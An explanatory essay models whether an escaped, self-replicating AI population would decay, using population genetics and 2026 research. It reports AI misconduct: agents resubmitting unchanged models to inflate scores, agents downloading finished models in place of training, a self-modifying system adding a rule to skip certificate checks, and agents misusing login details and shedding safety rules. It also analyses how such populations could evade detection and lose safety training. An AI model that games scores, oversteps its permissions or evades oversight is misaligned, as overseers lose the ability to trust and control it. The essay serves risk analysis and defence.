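where *γ_d* is the value for harmful changes and *γ_b* the value for beneficial ones. If both equal 0.1, a population needs 82 beneficial changes per 100 harmful ones. It needs 37 at 0.5, 14 at 1, and about 2 at 2. Harmful changes of intermediate size again do the most damage, with the peak where *γ_d* is 1.

When selection is very weak, the exponentials are close to 1, and the condition becomes that the number of gains times their average size must equal the number of losses times their average size. The same condition applies to a single lineage that always continues from its newest version. Melissa and Desai tested their formula on populations with at least 100 new changes per generation, so it is less reliable for groups of twenty.

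Lin and colleagues' trading agents had at most 75 helpful changes per 100 harmful ones under the open rule, a much better ratio than organisms have. If each helpful change raised fitness by 5% and each harmful one lowered it by 5%, a single line without selection would lose about 17% of its fitness over 100 accepted changes. Gains of about 7% each instead would cancel the loss.

Melissa and Desai's formula implies that even moderate selection would produce steady improvement at this ratio, since a population with *γ* at 0.5 needs only 37 helpful changes per 100. This would hold only for abilities under selection, and helpful changes might become rarer once the agent had made the easy ones.

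A population of any size therefore dies out if *R*·e^(−*U*) stays below 1. If it is above 1 and no changes are beneficial, the population decays quickly when *N* is below about e^(*U*/*s*)/*s*, the size at which *n₀*·*s* equals 1. With *U* at 0.13, that size is about 270 systems if each harmful change reduces fitness by 5%, and 10 if each reduces it by 20%. With *U* at 0.5, the sizes are about 440,000 and 61. Populations need to be roughly ten times these sizes to nearly stop the ratchet, but far smaller ones are enough if even a few percent of changes are beneficial.

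## What can AI lineages do that organisms cannot?

An AI lineage can copy itself exactly, restore a stored ancestor, test a change before passing it on, choose its changes deliberately, merge with other lineages and replace a damaged model with a newly released one. Organisms have rough equivalents of a few of these, such as sex and dormant seeds, but nothing as precise. Each ability weakens a specific part of the decay argument but requires something that a small lineage may lack, such as storage, computing time or knowledge of what it has lost.

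### Copying without changing

The decay argument assumes that each generation changes what it passes on. Organisms can't avoid this, but an agent can copy its files exactly and leave the copy unmodified. A few of Hintze's populations did much the same once they had switched off their own mutations.

Copying even some descendants exactly helps preserve undamaged systems. Suppose 1,000 systems acquire an average of 0.5 harmful changes per descendant, and each change lowers fitness by 20%. On average, about 82 systems would be undamaged. If the systems modified only half of their descendants and copied the rest exactly, the average would fall to 0.25 changes per descendant, and about 290 systems would be undamaged. In a population of 20, the number of undamaged systems would rise from one or two to about six, which would slow the ratchet without stopping it.

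A lineage that never changes can't adapt to new defenses. If a server company introduces an identity check that the agent's code can't handle, every copy fails at once because they all run the same code. A lineage that modifies some of its copies is more likely to have one that can pass the check.

Exact copying also preserves any damage that is already there. It can hold a lineage at its current level, but repair takes something more.

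### Restoring an ancestor

An AI lineage can store an exact copy of an earlier version, called a checkpoint, and restore it later. This lets it undo losses that Muller's ratchet makes permanent in organisms. Restoring a checkpoint can reverse fifty generations of damage in one step, so the argument from Muller's ratchet can have a false conclusion even if all its premises are true. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses the same principle when it returns to an earlier agent in its archive.

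Storing an ancestor costs little. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and an agent's code and notes take up far less. Keeping the copies safe is harder than paying for storage if the lineage depends on rented servers. Suppose it stores an ancestor on three servers, each of which has a 10% chance of disappearing in any month. If it never replaces a lost copy, the chance that at least one remains after two years is about 22%. If it checks every month and replaces any lost copies, the chance is about 98%. These figures assume that the servers disappear independently, but three servers rented through one account could all vanish on the same day.

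Restoring an earlier version also requires identifying the right one. Suppose an agent has kept its last 100 versions and discovers that its planner fails on jobs longer than a day. If the fault has been present in every version since it first appeared, the agent can find the last sound version in about seven tests by testing the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. The agent has to notice the fault before it can start this search.

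Inherited faults can easily go unnoticed. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on the self-modifying system Hyperagents. Some of its practice tasks used security certificates that no outside authority had verified, and the system added a permanent instruction to skip the certificate check. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after evolving further on a clean set. The fault apparently persisted because the clean tasks didn't penalize it.

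An ancestor also lacks everything its descendants have learned. Restoring the version from forty generations ago might bring back a sound planner but lose the code that handles a new identity check. The agent can often reapply useful changes to code and notes one at a time. But training changes weights throughout the model, so the agent would probably have to repeat the later training on the restored version, and it would need the data to do so.

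The ability to restore earlier versions is itself heritable. Pu and colleagues warn that a system able to modify its own rollback procedure could undermine it. An agent that deletes old versions to save storage prevents all its descendants from restoring them.

### Testing a change before passing it on

In organisms, a mutation reaches the offspring before the environment has tested it. An AI agent can test a modified copy before adopting it, so a bad change wastes only computing time. This undercuts the premise that no outside check removes damaged versions, as long as the test's correct answers come from outside the lineage and the test is large enough to detect small drops in capability.

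An Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), shows how much damage a carefully designed test can miss. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic also developed, trained small language models to stop one of ten undesirable behaviors, such as deceiving users or giving in to their mistaken beliefs. A separate program then checked whether each trained model had kept its general abilities, using 300 knowledge questions, 200 math problems and 200 tasks that required following precise instructions. It rejected a training method only if the model did worse than the original by more than the margins of error on one of the three, which in practice meant a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points.

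The best method for each of the ten behaviors passed this check. But all ten lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. If the training had no real effect on that ability, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and all ten would fall about once in a thousand times. The true probability is higher because several runs shared a starting model and a baseline. Still, the pattern suggests a real loss, which no single comparison could confirm and which every later version in a lineage would inherit.

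### Choosing changes on purpose

Making changes deliberately weakens the premise that most changes do harm. How much it does so depends on how good AI systems are at improving AI systems. Evidence from 2026 suggests that they do this well when people have defined the goal and supplied a reliable score, and are much less dependable otherwise.

In the Anthropic study, five agents worked in parallel on each behavior for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of published methods, proposed one of its own, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received a score. The agents could also read each other's results. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, and that these methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. One agent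 added to the shared survey a remedy for forgetting, which was to train the model against a frozen copy of the original.

Twenty-eight human researchers also proposed methods, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven behaviors the humans worked on. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Wen and colleagues' earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reports that agents also outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

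In the Anthropic study, every attempt started from the same original model, so a harmful attempt left no damage in the weights of the next one. The agents therefore did not form a lineage in the sense that matters for decay. Only code, notes and scores accumulated across attempts. People had also made the scores meaningful by choosing the ten behaviors, inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate benchmark, and writing the rules.

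Those rules mattered because some agents cheated. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Resubmitting does not harm the model, but it would leave an inflated score in the records that a lineage uses to judge later versions.

One experiment suggests that a somewhat damaged descendant might still be able to improve a better ancestor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable on a general index. Sonnet 5's best solution closed 65% of the gap to perfect behavior, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But the experiment concerned behavior more than ability, the early version had already received some training of this kind, and other Claude models did the scoring.

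Training a model to do more is harder to automate. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, gave agents ten hours on one graphics processor to train a small base model (one that can continue text but has not yet learned to follow instructions) for a particular test. The agents worked without human help on four base models and seven tests. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives newer results on the same benchmark:

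| Model | Weighted average score |
|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5 |
| Base models shown a few solved examples | 18.1 |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in March 2026 | 23.2 |
| Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 |
| Trained by TrainExplorer, using GLM-5.2 | 39.0 |
| Developers' own instruction-tuned versions | 51.1 |

The agents improved quickly within a year, but part of their gain was easy to achieve. Showing a base model a few solved examples, without any training, raised its score by more than ten points. Base models also have a lot of room for improvement, so even a roughly sensible change will often help. A lineage would instead modify a finished model, which is easier to damage.

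Results also varied widely from run to run. On a test of calling software functions, models that GPT-5.2 had trained averaged 52.5%, with a standard deviation of 40.8 points. A laboratory can repeat a failed run, but a lineage that always continues from its newest version would have to continue from the failed model.

Agents tend to stick with their first idea, too. TrainExplorer counters this by listing training strategies from more than 300 papers and by changing only one component at a time, so it can tell which change helped. On the smallest base model, it scored 37.8 with both features, 34.2 without the one-change rule, and 32.5 without the list.

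Agents inside companies still depend on people for longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated research intern, defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor. Yet over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

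These are the company's own measurements, and an AI classifier estimated the success rates. An intervention may also have saved time on a task the agent would have finished anyway. But humans contributed most in choosing goals and judging results, which a lineage without human help would have to do itself.

### Merging with another lineage

The closest AI equivalent of sex is model merging, which combines two trained models into one, usually by averaging their weights. A lineage can then recover an ability it has lost from another lineage that still has it. Merging therefore makes accumulated damage less likely to become permanent loss, and it makes a small population less fragile as long as its members have lost different abilities.

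Merging can produce a model better than any of its parents. Gilestro trained three specialists from one base model, each on a different kind of task. With a 0.5-billion-parameter base, the merged model scored 0.65 across all the tasks, compared with 0.59 for the best specialist. With 7 billion parameters, the scores were 0.87 and 0.81. On harder tasks, though, the average of the 7-billion-parameter specialists only matched the best of them, at 0.41, while sending each question to the right specialist scored 0.50. When three models are averaged, a change found in only one of them keeps a third of its strength, which is enough for an easy task but not always for a hard one.

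The experiment in which Gilestro protected old skills with real examples mainly tested what happens when lineages keep merging. Three lineages started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and each learned six skills, one per generation, such as answering science questions or working out what a pronoun refers to. They learned the skills in different orders, so early on each had skills the others lacked, but by the end all three had learned all six. The table shows average accuracy across the six skills after the last generation, from three random seeds per rule.

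| Rule for merging | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge with another lineage every generation | 0.27 |
| The same, but practicing old skills on examples the model wrote itself | 0.31 |
| Merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged parent | 0.79 |
| Merge through generation 2, then stop | 0.79 |

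The lineages that merged with one another every generation kept pace with the others for three generations, then fell from 0.65 to 0.27. They lost skills they had already learned, scoring only 0.24 on them, while the lineages that never merged or could refuse to merge stayed near 0.78. Routine merging intended to remedy decay could therefore speed it up.

Lineages that could refuse bad mergers at first scored 0.68, compared with 0.60 for lineages that never merged, but the lead disappeared. They refused 44% of proposed mergers in the first generation and all of them in the sixth. Merging helped them learn faster but didn't raise the level they finally reached, which was the same level a single model reached when it learned all six skills alone. Replacing the weakest lineage with a copy of the strongest after every generation didn't change this.

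Merging with an ancestor was much safer than merging with another lineage, and it did better in every random seed. Gilestro compares it to a seed bank, the dormant seeds in soil that let a plant population breed with earlier generations. The ancestor lacks the three newest skills but has learned nothing that contradicts its descendant. Even so, these lineages finished well below those that never merged, probably because averaging with a model that lacks the newest skills weakens those skills. The experiment did not test replacing a damaged descendant with a restored ancestor.

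### Conflicting answer conventions

Two of the six datasets had questions with two options, but one required the answer "yes" or "no" and the other required "1" or "2". A merged model may answer a yes-or-no question with "1", which the test marks wrong even if the model interpreted the question correctly. If two parent models answer the same kind of question in conflicting ways, their child cannot match both.

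Gilestro tested how conflicting conventions affect merging. Two specialists learned opposite conventions for the request "sort this list", which doesn't specify a direction. On those requests, each parent scored between 0.23 and 0.25, and the merged model scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 in three seeds. Specialists that learned unrelated tasks merged without harm, and longer training raised the merged model's score from 0.76 to 0.95, so difference alone does not make two models incompatible.

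A lineage could screen potential merge partners by comparing their answers to the same questions. Across 39 pairs of specialists, the share of questions on which the parents disagreed moderately predicted how much capability merging would lose (rank correlation 0.45), but the distance between their weights did not. The comparison takes computing time, however, and covers only the questions tested.

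The timing of the collapse in lineages that always merged doesn't fit the otherwise plausible explanation that conflicting conventions caused it. Gilestro ran two more schedules. In one, every lineage met the conflicting pair of datasets in the first two generations, and in the other, in the last two. With the early conflict, accuracy dipped, recovered by generation 3, then collapsed from generation 5 and ended at 0.28. With the late conflict, it collapsed from generation 4, before the lineages had met the conflicting pair, and ended at 0.39. Lineages that never merged ended at about 0.8.

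In Gilestro's interpretation, conflicts determine how much each merger harms the lineage, while some factor that grows with each generation determines when the lineage stops recovering. That factor could be the amount of training a model has had or the number of skills it holds. The two rose together in every schedule, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Refusals also rose with each generation, whether or not the partner had anything new to offer.

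The experiment covers only six generations and one base model, and every lineage practiced its old skills throughout. Forgetting was therefore never a serious problem for merging to solve, so the results may understate merging's value to a lineage that has already lost abilities. Averaging weights also requires models of the same shape, so lineages that run different models could not use it.

### When the members grade each other

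Accepting or refusing a merger depends on a score. When that score comes from the population itself, the population can settle on a poor consensus, as in Gilestro's simulation. Each simulated agent had twelve settings, and the best value of one setting could depend on the others, so improving them one at a time could leave an agent stuck at a combination that no single change would improve. An agent's score combined its true performance with how closely it agreed with the other agents.

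The full system scored agents partly on true performance, let them recombine and protected unusual agents from elimination. It came close to the best possible solution. Gilestro then removed one feature at a time:

- **Without true performance in the score**, the agents settled on a shared answer that was wrong.
- **Without recombination**, they got stuck on solutions that they could not improve by small steps.
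- **Without protection for unusual agents**, they settled too early on a worse answer and lost variety fastest.

The failures without recombination and without protection suggest that merging and variety also matter, though neither made up for the missing outside check. The sizes of these effects depend on choices that Gilestro did not vary.

Real lineages might agree even more readily than the simulated agents, because their members usually start as copies. If a planner marks a job as finished whenever its log file is empty, ten copies that review each other's work will probably all accept the empty log. Their agreement is then no better evidence than one opinion. A server's reply or a failed payment is a better check because the copies can't change it by agreeing with each other.

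### Downloading a new model

A lineage can replace its model instead of repairing it. It can download a newly released one, connect it to its existing code and notes, and delete the old weights, which removes all the forgetting and model collapse they had accumulated. This also weakens the premise that the lineage has no outside check, because the new model's developer has tested it and trained it on data from outside the lineage. In Gilestro's terms, this is much more immigration than a few real examples per generation.

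Rank and colleagues report that some agents already take this shortcut, downloading a finished instruction-tuned model when asked to train their own. The benchmark counts this as cheating, but a lineage would have no reason to avoid it. The developers' own versions of the small models scored 51.1 on average, compared with 39.0 for the best automated training. An agent's own training can still do better on a single narrow skill. TrainExplorer's models reached 92% on function calling, compared with 85% for the developers' versions, which have to handle many tasks.

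When an agent switches to a new model, it loses whatever the old model had learned about the lineage's planner or memory format, unless the agent also wrote it down. Notes and instructions that suited the old model may work badly with the new one. For example, one of So and colleagues' agents misused login details far more often after a change of model. The new model may also need more expensive hardware, or its safety training may lead it to refuse work that the old one did.

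Replacing the model doesn't repair damage to the harness. The agent needs working code to find a release, download it, start it and check that it runs, and a lineage that can no longer do this can't recover by downloading a better model. A lineage that regularly replaces its model would depend on developers continuing to publish weights, and would inherit only its code, tools and notes from its ancestors.

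## Would a rogue AI population in the wild decay?

A rogue AI population would probably lose abilities it doesn't use and keep those it needs to copy itself, pay for servers and avoid deletion. How quickly it lost them would depend on how many of its systems varied separately, how often they changed themselves and what tested the changes.

Any figures for a rogue AI population in the wild are assumptions, because the evidence comes from tests. Experiments have shown that some models can copy themselves to other machines in controlled networks. When Futurism covered this work in May 2026 in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly knew of no case in the wild and thought the models' size would almost certainly get them caught before they spread far. At the end of October, *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic,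 2026) still described self-replicating AI as a future threat, though one that Anthropic warns will arrive soon.

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. They were part of a company's evaluation and did not have to pay their own way, so they were not a self-sustaining population. If all 1,200 ran identical files, they would count as one system for selection.

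### Counting separate lineages

Suppose a rogue population runs on 1,000 servers. The number of separately varying systems depends on where their changes come from.

| How the servers change | Separately varying systems | Where a harmful change spreads |
|---|---|---|
| They never change | 1 | no harmful changes arise |
| All install updates written by one system | 1 | every server |
| Ten groups, each with its own updates | 10 | 100 servers |
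| Every server changes itself | 1,000 | that server's descendants |

If harmful changes arise at the same rate as in the trading agents, they accumulate quickly through the ratchet in populations of fewer than about 10 systems when each change reduces the number of descendants by 20%, and in populations of fewer than about 270 when each reduces it by 5%. Ten groups would therefore have borderline protection against the more harmful changes and almost none against the milder ones.

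A rogue population might well share updates among its members, because this saves work. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, call this horizontal transmission, because features pass between members of the same generation as well as from parent to child. They argue that the more freely lineages share improvements, the less natural selection explains about them. Sharing could either slow decay or speed it up. A repair that one server finds could reach all the others within a day, and so could an update that deletes a slow but important test.

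The number of versions can also differ between parts of the same system. If every server runs the same downloaded model but keeps its own notes and tools, the population has one version of the weights and up to 1,000 versions of the harness. In that case, only the harness can decay.

Defenders would reduce the number of rogue systems from time to time. When a population's size varies, population geneticists estimate its long-term exposure to drift with the harmonic mean of its sizes across generations, which depends mostly on the smallest values. A population with 1,000 separately varying systems in nine generations out of ten, and 10 in the tenth, drifts about as fast as one with a constant 92. Growing back restores the number of systems but not the lost versions.

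### How often the systems change themselves

Defenders need to know how many days decay would take, but biological models give time in generations. The trading agents accepted a harmful change in about 12.4% of updates, and the table applies that rate to a single line in which nothing removes the damage. Its last column shows how long 175 generations would take, which is the average survival time of one set of populations simulated by Gabriel and colleagues. Those populations could hold up to 512 members and acquired harmful changes about four times as fast as the trading agents, so the column is only a rough guide.

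| Updates | Harmful changes per year | Time for 175 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 45 | 6 months |
| Weekly | 6 | 3.4 years |
| Monthly | 1.5 | 15 years |

An agent whose code works has little reason to rewrite it every day. If server companies kept introducing new checks, it would have to change its code more often, which could speed up decay. A population that nobody disturbed could change rarely and last for years.

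### What would test the changes

The environment would test whether a rogue AI population could still pay for servers and set up copies, regardless of how the systems rated their own abilities.

Such checks work less well when more of a system's success is luck. Boudry and Friederich take this point from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats natural selection as a matter of degree, weaker when survival depends less on an individual's own features. If a server company closes every account in one region, sound and broken planners there disappear together. If it closes a random half of all accounts, sound systems keep their relative advantage, but the population can survive fewer harmful changes, just as a virus can survive fewer harmful mutations when a drug halves its offspring.

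Defenders who delete only the systems they recognize would leave behind those that evade recognition. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Evasion would therefore be among the last abilities to decay, because each attempt to remove the population would select for it again.

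Evading detection does not require most of a capable model's skills. A system could lose its skill at chemistry, translation or long-term planning and still avoid detection, though the loss would matter if it sold that skill to pay for its servers.

### The dispute over blind selection

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in *PNAS* that AI systems might soon undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguished breeder scenarios, in which humans set the goals and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. Boudry argued against them in May in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), published in Quillette, and then in a shorter commentary in *PNAS*. The three replied in July.

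Boudry's case relies on a definition that he and Friederich take from biology, in which a population is domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this definition, because most choose their own mates. Present AI systems are fully domesticated, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making varied copies of itself. Domesticated populations can still be dangerous, as with dogs bred to fight.

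The biologists mainly object that animal breeders selected for traits such as fur color or milk yield, which had no effect on human control, while developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could weaken that control. Boudry answers that decades of selection for better chess programs have not made them any harder to control.

The two sides also disagree about models whose weights anyone can download. To the biologists, the easy copying and widespread modification of such models look "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that many human breeders with different aims are still breeders. Medieval farmers produced crop varieties through thousands of separate decisions, without a central program.

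In their reply, Müller and colleagues argue that breeding by humans can go wrong too, because developers can judge a complex system only by its behavior, which makes rare, catastrophic failures hard to find. They also worry that deceptive systems could gain leverage over people and use it to replicate. Boudry accepts that developers can judge only behavior, but points out that dog breeders did the same for millennia without knowing any genetics. He rejects the talk of deception, arguing that whether a language model deceives anyone has no effect on its future copies.

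Neither the July reply nor Boudry's two essays discuss whether copies would get worse. The dispute is about whether blind selection has begun or soon will, and the positions have different implications for decay.

If Boudry is right about present systems, the decay argument doesn't apply to them, because humans test each version, decide which to keep and can return to an earlier one. It would apply only to systems that escaped, where decay would support his reassurance. He expects dangerous drives such as self-preservation to emerge only after thousands or even millions of generations of blind selection. At one generation a day, a thousand generations take almost three years and a million take about 2,700. A small population that decayed within a few thousand generations might never develop such drives.

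Müller and colleagues have a reason to expect the opposite. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they argue that the critical milestone, potentially more important than human-level intelligence, is a threshold of complexity above which evolution can produce further complexity. If so, lineages below the threshold would not build up complexity, much as von Neumann proposed for machines that build other machines. The claim leaves open where the threshold lies and whether any existing system has crossed it.

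In an earlier paper, Boudry and Friederich write that natural selection needs copying that is accurate but not perfect. DNA copying makes roughly one error per 100,000 letters before repair and, in organisms such as plants and animals, at most about one per ten billion after repair. Boudry and Friederich ask whether variation in AI would come from copying errors or from deliberate changes, and whether the changes would be small or large. The source of variation matters most for decay, because checksums catch nearly all copying errors, so an escaped population would evolve or decay almost entirely through deliberate changes.

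Boudry and Friederich also doubt that escaped intelligent systems would leave their evolution to chance. They expect such systems to plan their own changes and ask why a superintelligence would submit to "a bumbling process of blind and unguided evolution". But planned changes improve a system only if it can tell whether they worked.

The biologists compare a possible AI escape to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Boudry objects that the virus came from a lineage that had spread in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, whereas AI systems have only reproduced under human control. The biologists answer that they were comparing the need for regulation. But if Boudry is right about the history, a newly escaped AI would be a poorly tested replicator, with many fragile parts that selection has not yet removed. It would also have more room for improvement than a virus that already spreads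 well, so its early changes might help more often.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest a way to tell when a system has entered this territory. They list five properties that together form a working evolutionary loop:

- The system can replicate or start new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in its descendants.
- It has a way to vary them, such as rewriting or further training.
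- Something selects among the variants, such as rewards, market success or survival.
- It has access to an environment, such as web browsers or cloud servers.

The agent on the rented server has all five. A lineage that decays would have them too, so the list can show that a population is able to evolve but not in which direction. To show the direction, an assessment would also need to measure how often changes are harmful and how quickly selection removes the harmful ones.

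### Improving toward the wrong target

A population that plans its own changes can become less able to replicate while its own tests show steady progress. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model this with a lineage whose members choose between two actions. In each generation only one action succeeds, and everyone who chose the other leaves no descendants. If a fraction *f* of members chooses action A, which succeeds with probability *p*, and each successful member leaves *m* descendants, the expected growth is

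log *m* + *p* · log *f* + (1 − *p*) · log(1 − *f*)

Growth is highest when *f* equals *p*, so the fastest-growing lineage divides its members in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose a lineage's copies can work on either of two online platforms, only one of which pays in each generation. Platform A pays in 70% of generations, and each copy that gets paid leaves three descendants.

| Share of copies on platform A | Typical growth per generation |
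|---|---|
| 50% | ×1.50 |
| 70% | ×1.63 |
| 95% | ×1.18 |
| 99% | ×0.75 |
| 100% | extinct the first time only B pays |

Now suppose the lineage tests new versions against a faulty record in which A almost always pays. Versions that move more copies to A score better, so the lineage keeps moving copies there until 99% of them work at A and the population shrinks by a quarter in a typical generation. Lo and Zhao prove that generating more variants only makes the lineage approach the wrong target faster.

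Natural selection can correct this, since lineages closer to 70% would outgrow the rest, though Lo and Zhao warn that the correction may be slow. It fails if all the copies use the same faulty record, because every lineage then moves toward 99%, leaving no better lineage for selection to favor.

No ability breaks in this example, so it isn't the kind of decay Muller's ratchet describes. But the lineage leaves fewer descendants each generation, and more computing power for self-improvement worsens this decline.

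### Safety training may go first

Decay would make a rogue population safer only if it removed dangerous abilities before restraint, and the opposite order seems more likely. Developers train models to refuse some requests, respect other people's accounts and accept shutdown. These behaviors don't help a rogue system replicate, and some hinder it.

If obeying a rule leaves a system with fewer descendants, selection can remove the rule faster than chance removes an unused skill. If 1% of a large population has lost a rule against using other people's login details, and systems that still obey it leave 5% fewer descendants than those that don't, half the population would lack the rule after about 90 generations. If they left 20% fewer, this would take about 21 generations. After 90 generations, the average system would have lost about a fifth of its unused skills, if each had the 0.26% chance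 per generation of breaking that the earlier example assumed.

Retraining could have the same effect without competition between systems. An agent that trains its model on records of jobs it completed leaves out the jobs it refused, because they produced no results. Refusals would then become rare in the training data and could disappear like other rare content. This is an inference from how model collapse works, and it would be easy to test. The agents studied by So and colleagues lost written safety rules in a similar way, since any rule that slowed them down made their scores worse.

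In defending present systems, Boudry argues that models have become better behaved because laboratories retrain any that misbehave, which makes apparent deception a disadvantage. An escaped system would no longer face that pressure. The biologists also mention a trade-off between usefulness and controllability, and selection for earning money in an escaped population would not favor controllability.

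Some restraint might last longer than this suggests. A commenter on Boudry's essay argued that feral dogs still behave much more like pets than wolves do, because their ancestors' breeding limits how they develop. Training may likewise leave habits spread too widely through a model's weights to disappear quickly. A lineage that regularly replaced its model with a new release would also acquire that release's safety training.

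Losing general skill could also make a system more dangerous for a while. The danger would be greatest if an agent's judgment declined before its ability to act. For example, an agent that no longer recognized which servers belonged to a hospital could cause harm that its undamaged ancestor would have avoided.

### Persisting without improving

Computer viruses show that a replicator can remain a problem without improving. Boudry and Friederich classify most of them as a marginal case of natural selection, because they copy themselves without any source of variation. Such viruses can't evolve or decay, and they keep spreading as long as enough machines have the weakness they use.

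An AI population that stopped modifying itself could end up in the same position. It would have an advantage over a computer virus, because a language model can respond to new situations without any heritable change. For example, an unmodified model may be able to read a website's new sign-up page and continue, where a fixed program would stop working. The population might therefore last much longer than an unchanging virus, though a change that no copy could handle would stop them all at once.

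Decay could also produce a much simpler system, like Hintze's stripped-down lineage that kept copying itself. A population like this would lose the abilities that make advanced AI especially dangerous and become easier to run on ordinary machines. Boudry notes that people have fought computer viruses for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome, and he expects a similar contest with escaped AI, though he doesn't claim it would be harmless.

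The biologists are less reassured, since a replicator doesn't need intelligence to do harm. The rabies virus has no intelligence, but it changes the behavior of the mammals it infects. The biologists also argue that any efficient replicator will eventually use up resources that people need, which for AI would presumably be computing power and electricity.

Boudry counters that parasites rarely kill off their hosts and that viruses often become less deadly over time. Both patterns depend on the parasite needing its host. A virus that kills people too quickly may not reach the next person, but a rogue agent that disables a company's computers loses only those machines. Selection would favor agents that spare the servers they run on, but it might not protect anything else.

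### Damage before decay

A large or fast-growing population could do most of its harm before decay had any noticeable effect. Suppose it starts with 1,000 identical systems, each system leaves two working descendants per generation, and 12.4% of descendants acquire a harmful change. After ten generations, only 27% of the systems would be undamaged. But if mild damage didn't slow copying, the population would have grown to about a million, and about 270,000 of them would be undamaged, 270 times the starting number.

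While the population grows, the average system is worse than its ancestors, but there are far more good systems than before. Decay affects the outcome only after growth stops, when the ratchet can remove undamaged systems faster than they replace themselves. By then, the population may have been stealing, spamming or using up computing power for months.

The decay argument also concerns what happens over many generations, but a single capable system can do serious harm without having any descendants, for example by breaking into a power company in its first week.

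How quickly defenders respond is therefore likely to matter more than how quickly the population decays. Boudry thinks an escaped AI could threaten humanity only if it improved so fast that nobody had time to respond, which he considers very unlikely. He expects well-behaved AI systems to help track down rogue ones. The biologists want central and complete control of replication to prevent any escape, because partial control selects for AIs that evade it.

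A partial cleanup could speed up the population's decay, but it could also select for systems that are harder to detect. Suppose that defenders delete 99% of 1,000 separately varying systems. If the ten survivors were lucky, the population would be close to the size at which the ratchet turns quickly, and it would have lost most of its variety. If they survived because the defenders' tools didn't recognize them, nearly the whole next generation would inherit the traits that hid them. Systems would be less likely to survive by one trick if the cleanup used several unrelated methods.

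Rana and Singh propose that developers record the lineage of each high-impact agent, including its instructions, memories, tools and modified weights. They would also require each variant to carry a signature that its developer can revoke, and would forbid agents from deploying themselves without supervision. Investigators could use these records to learn which version had escaped and what its ancestors could do, but the records would become less useful with each change the escaped lineage made to itself.
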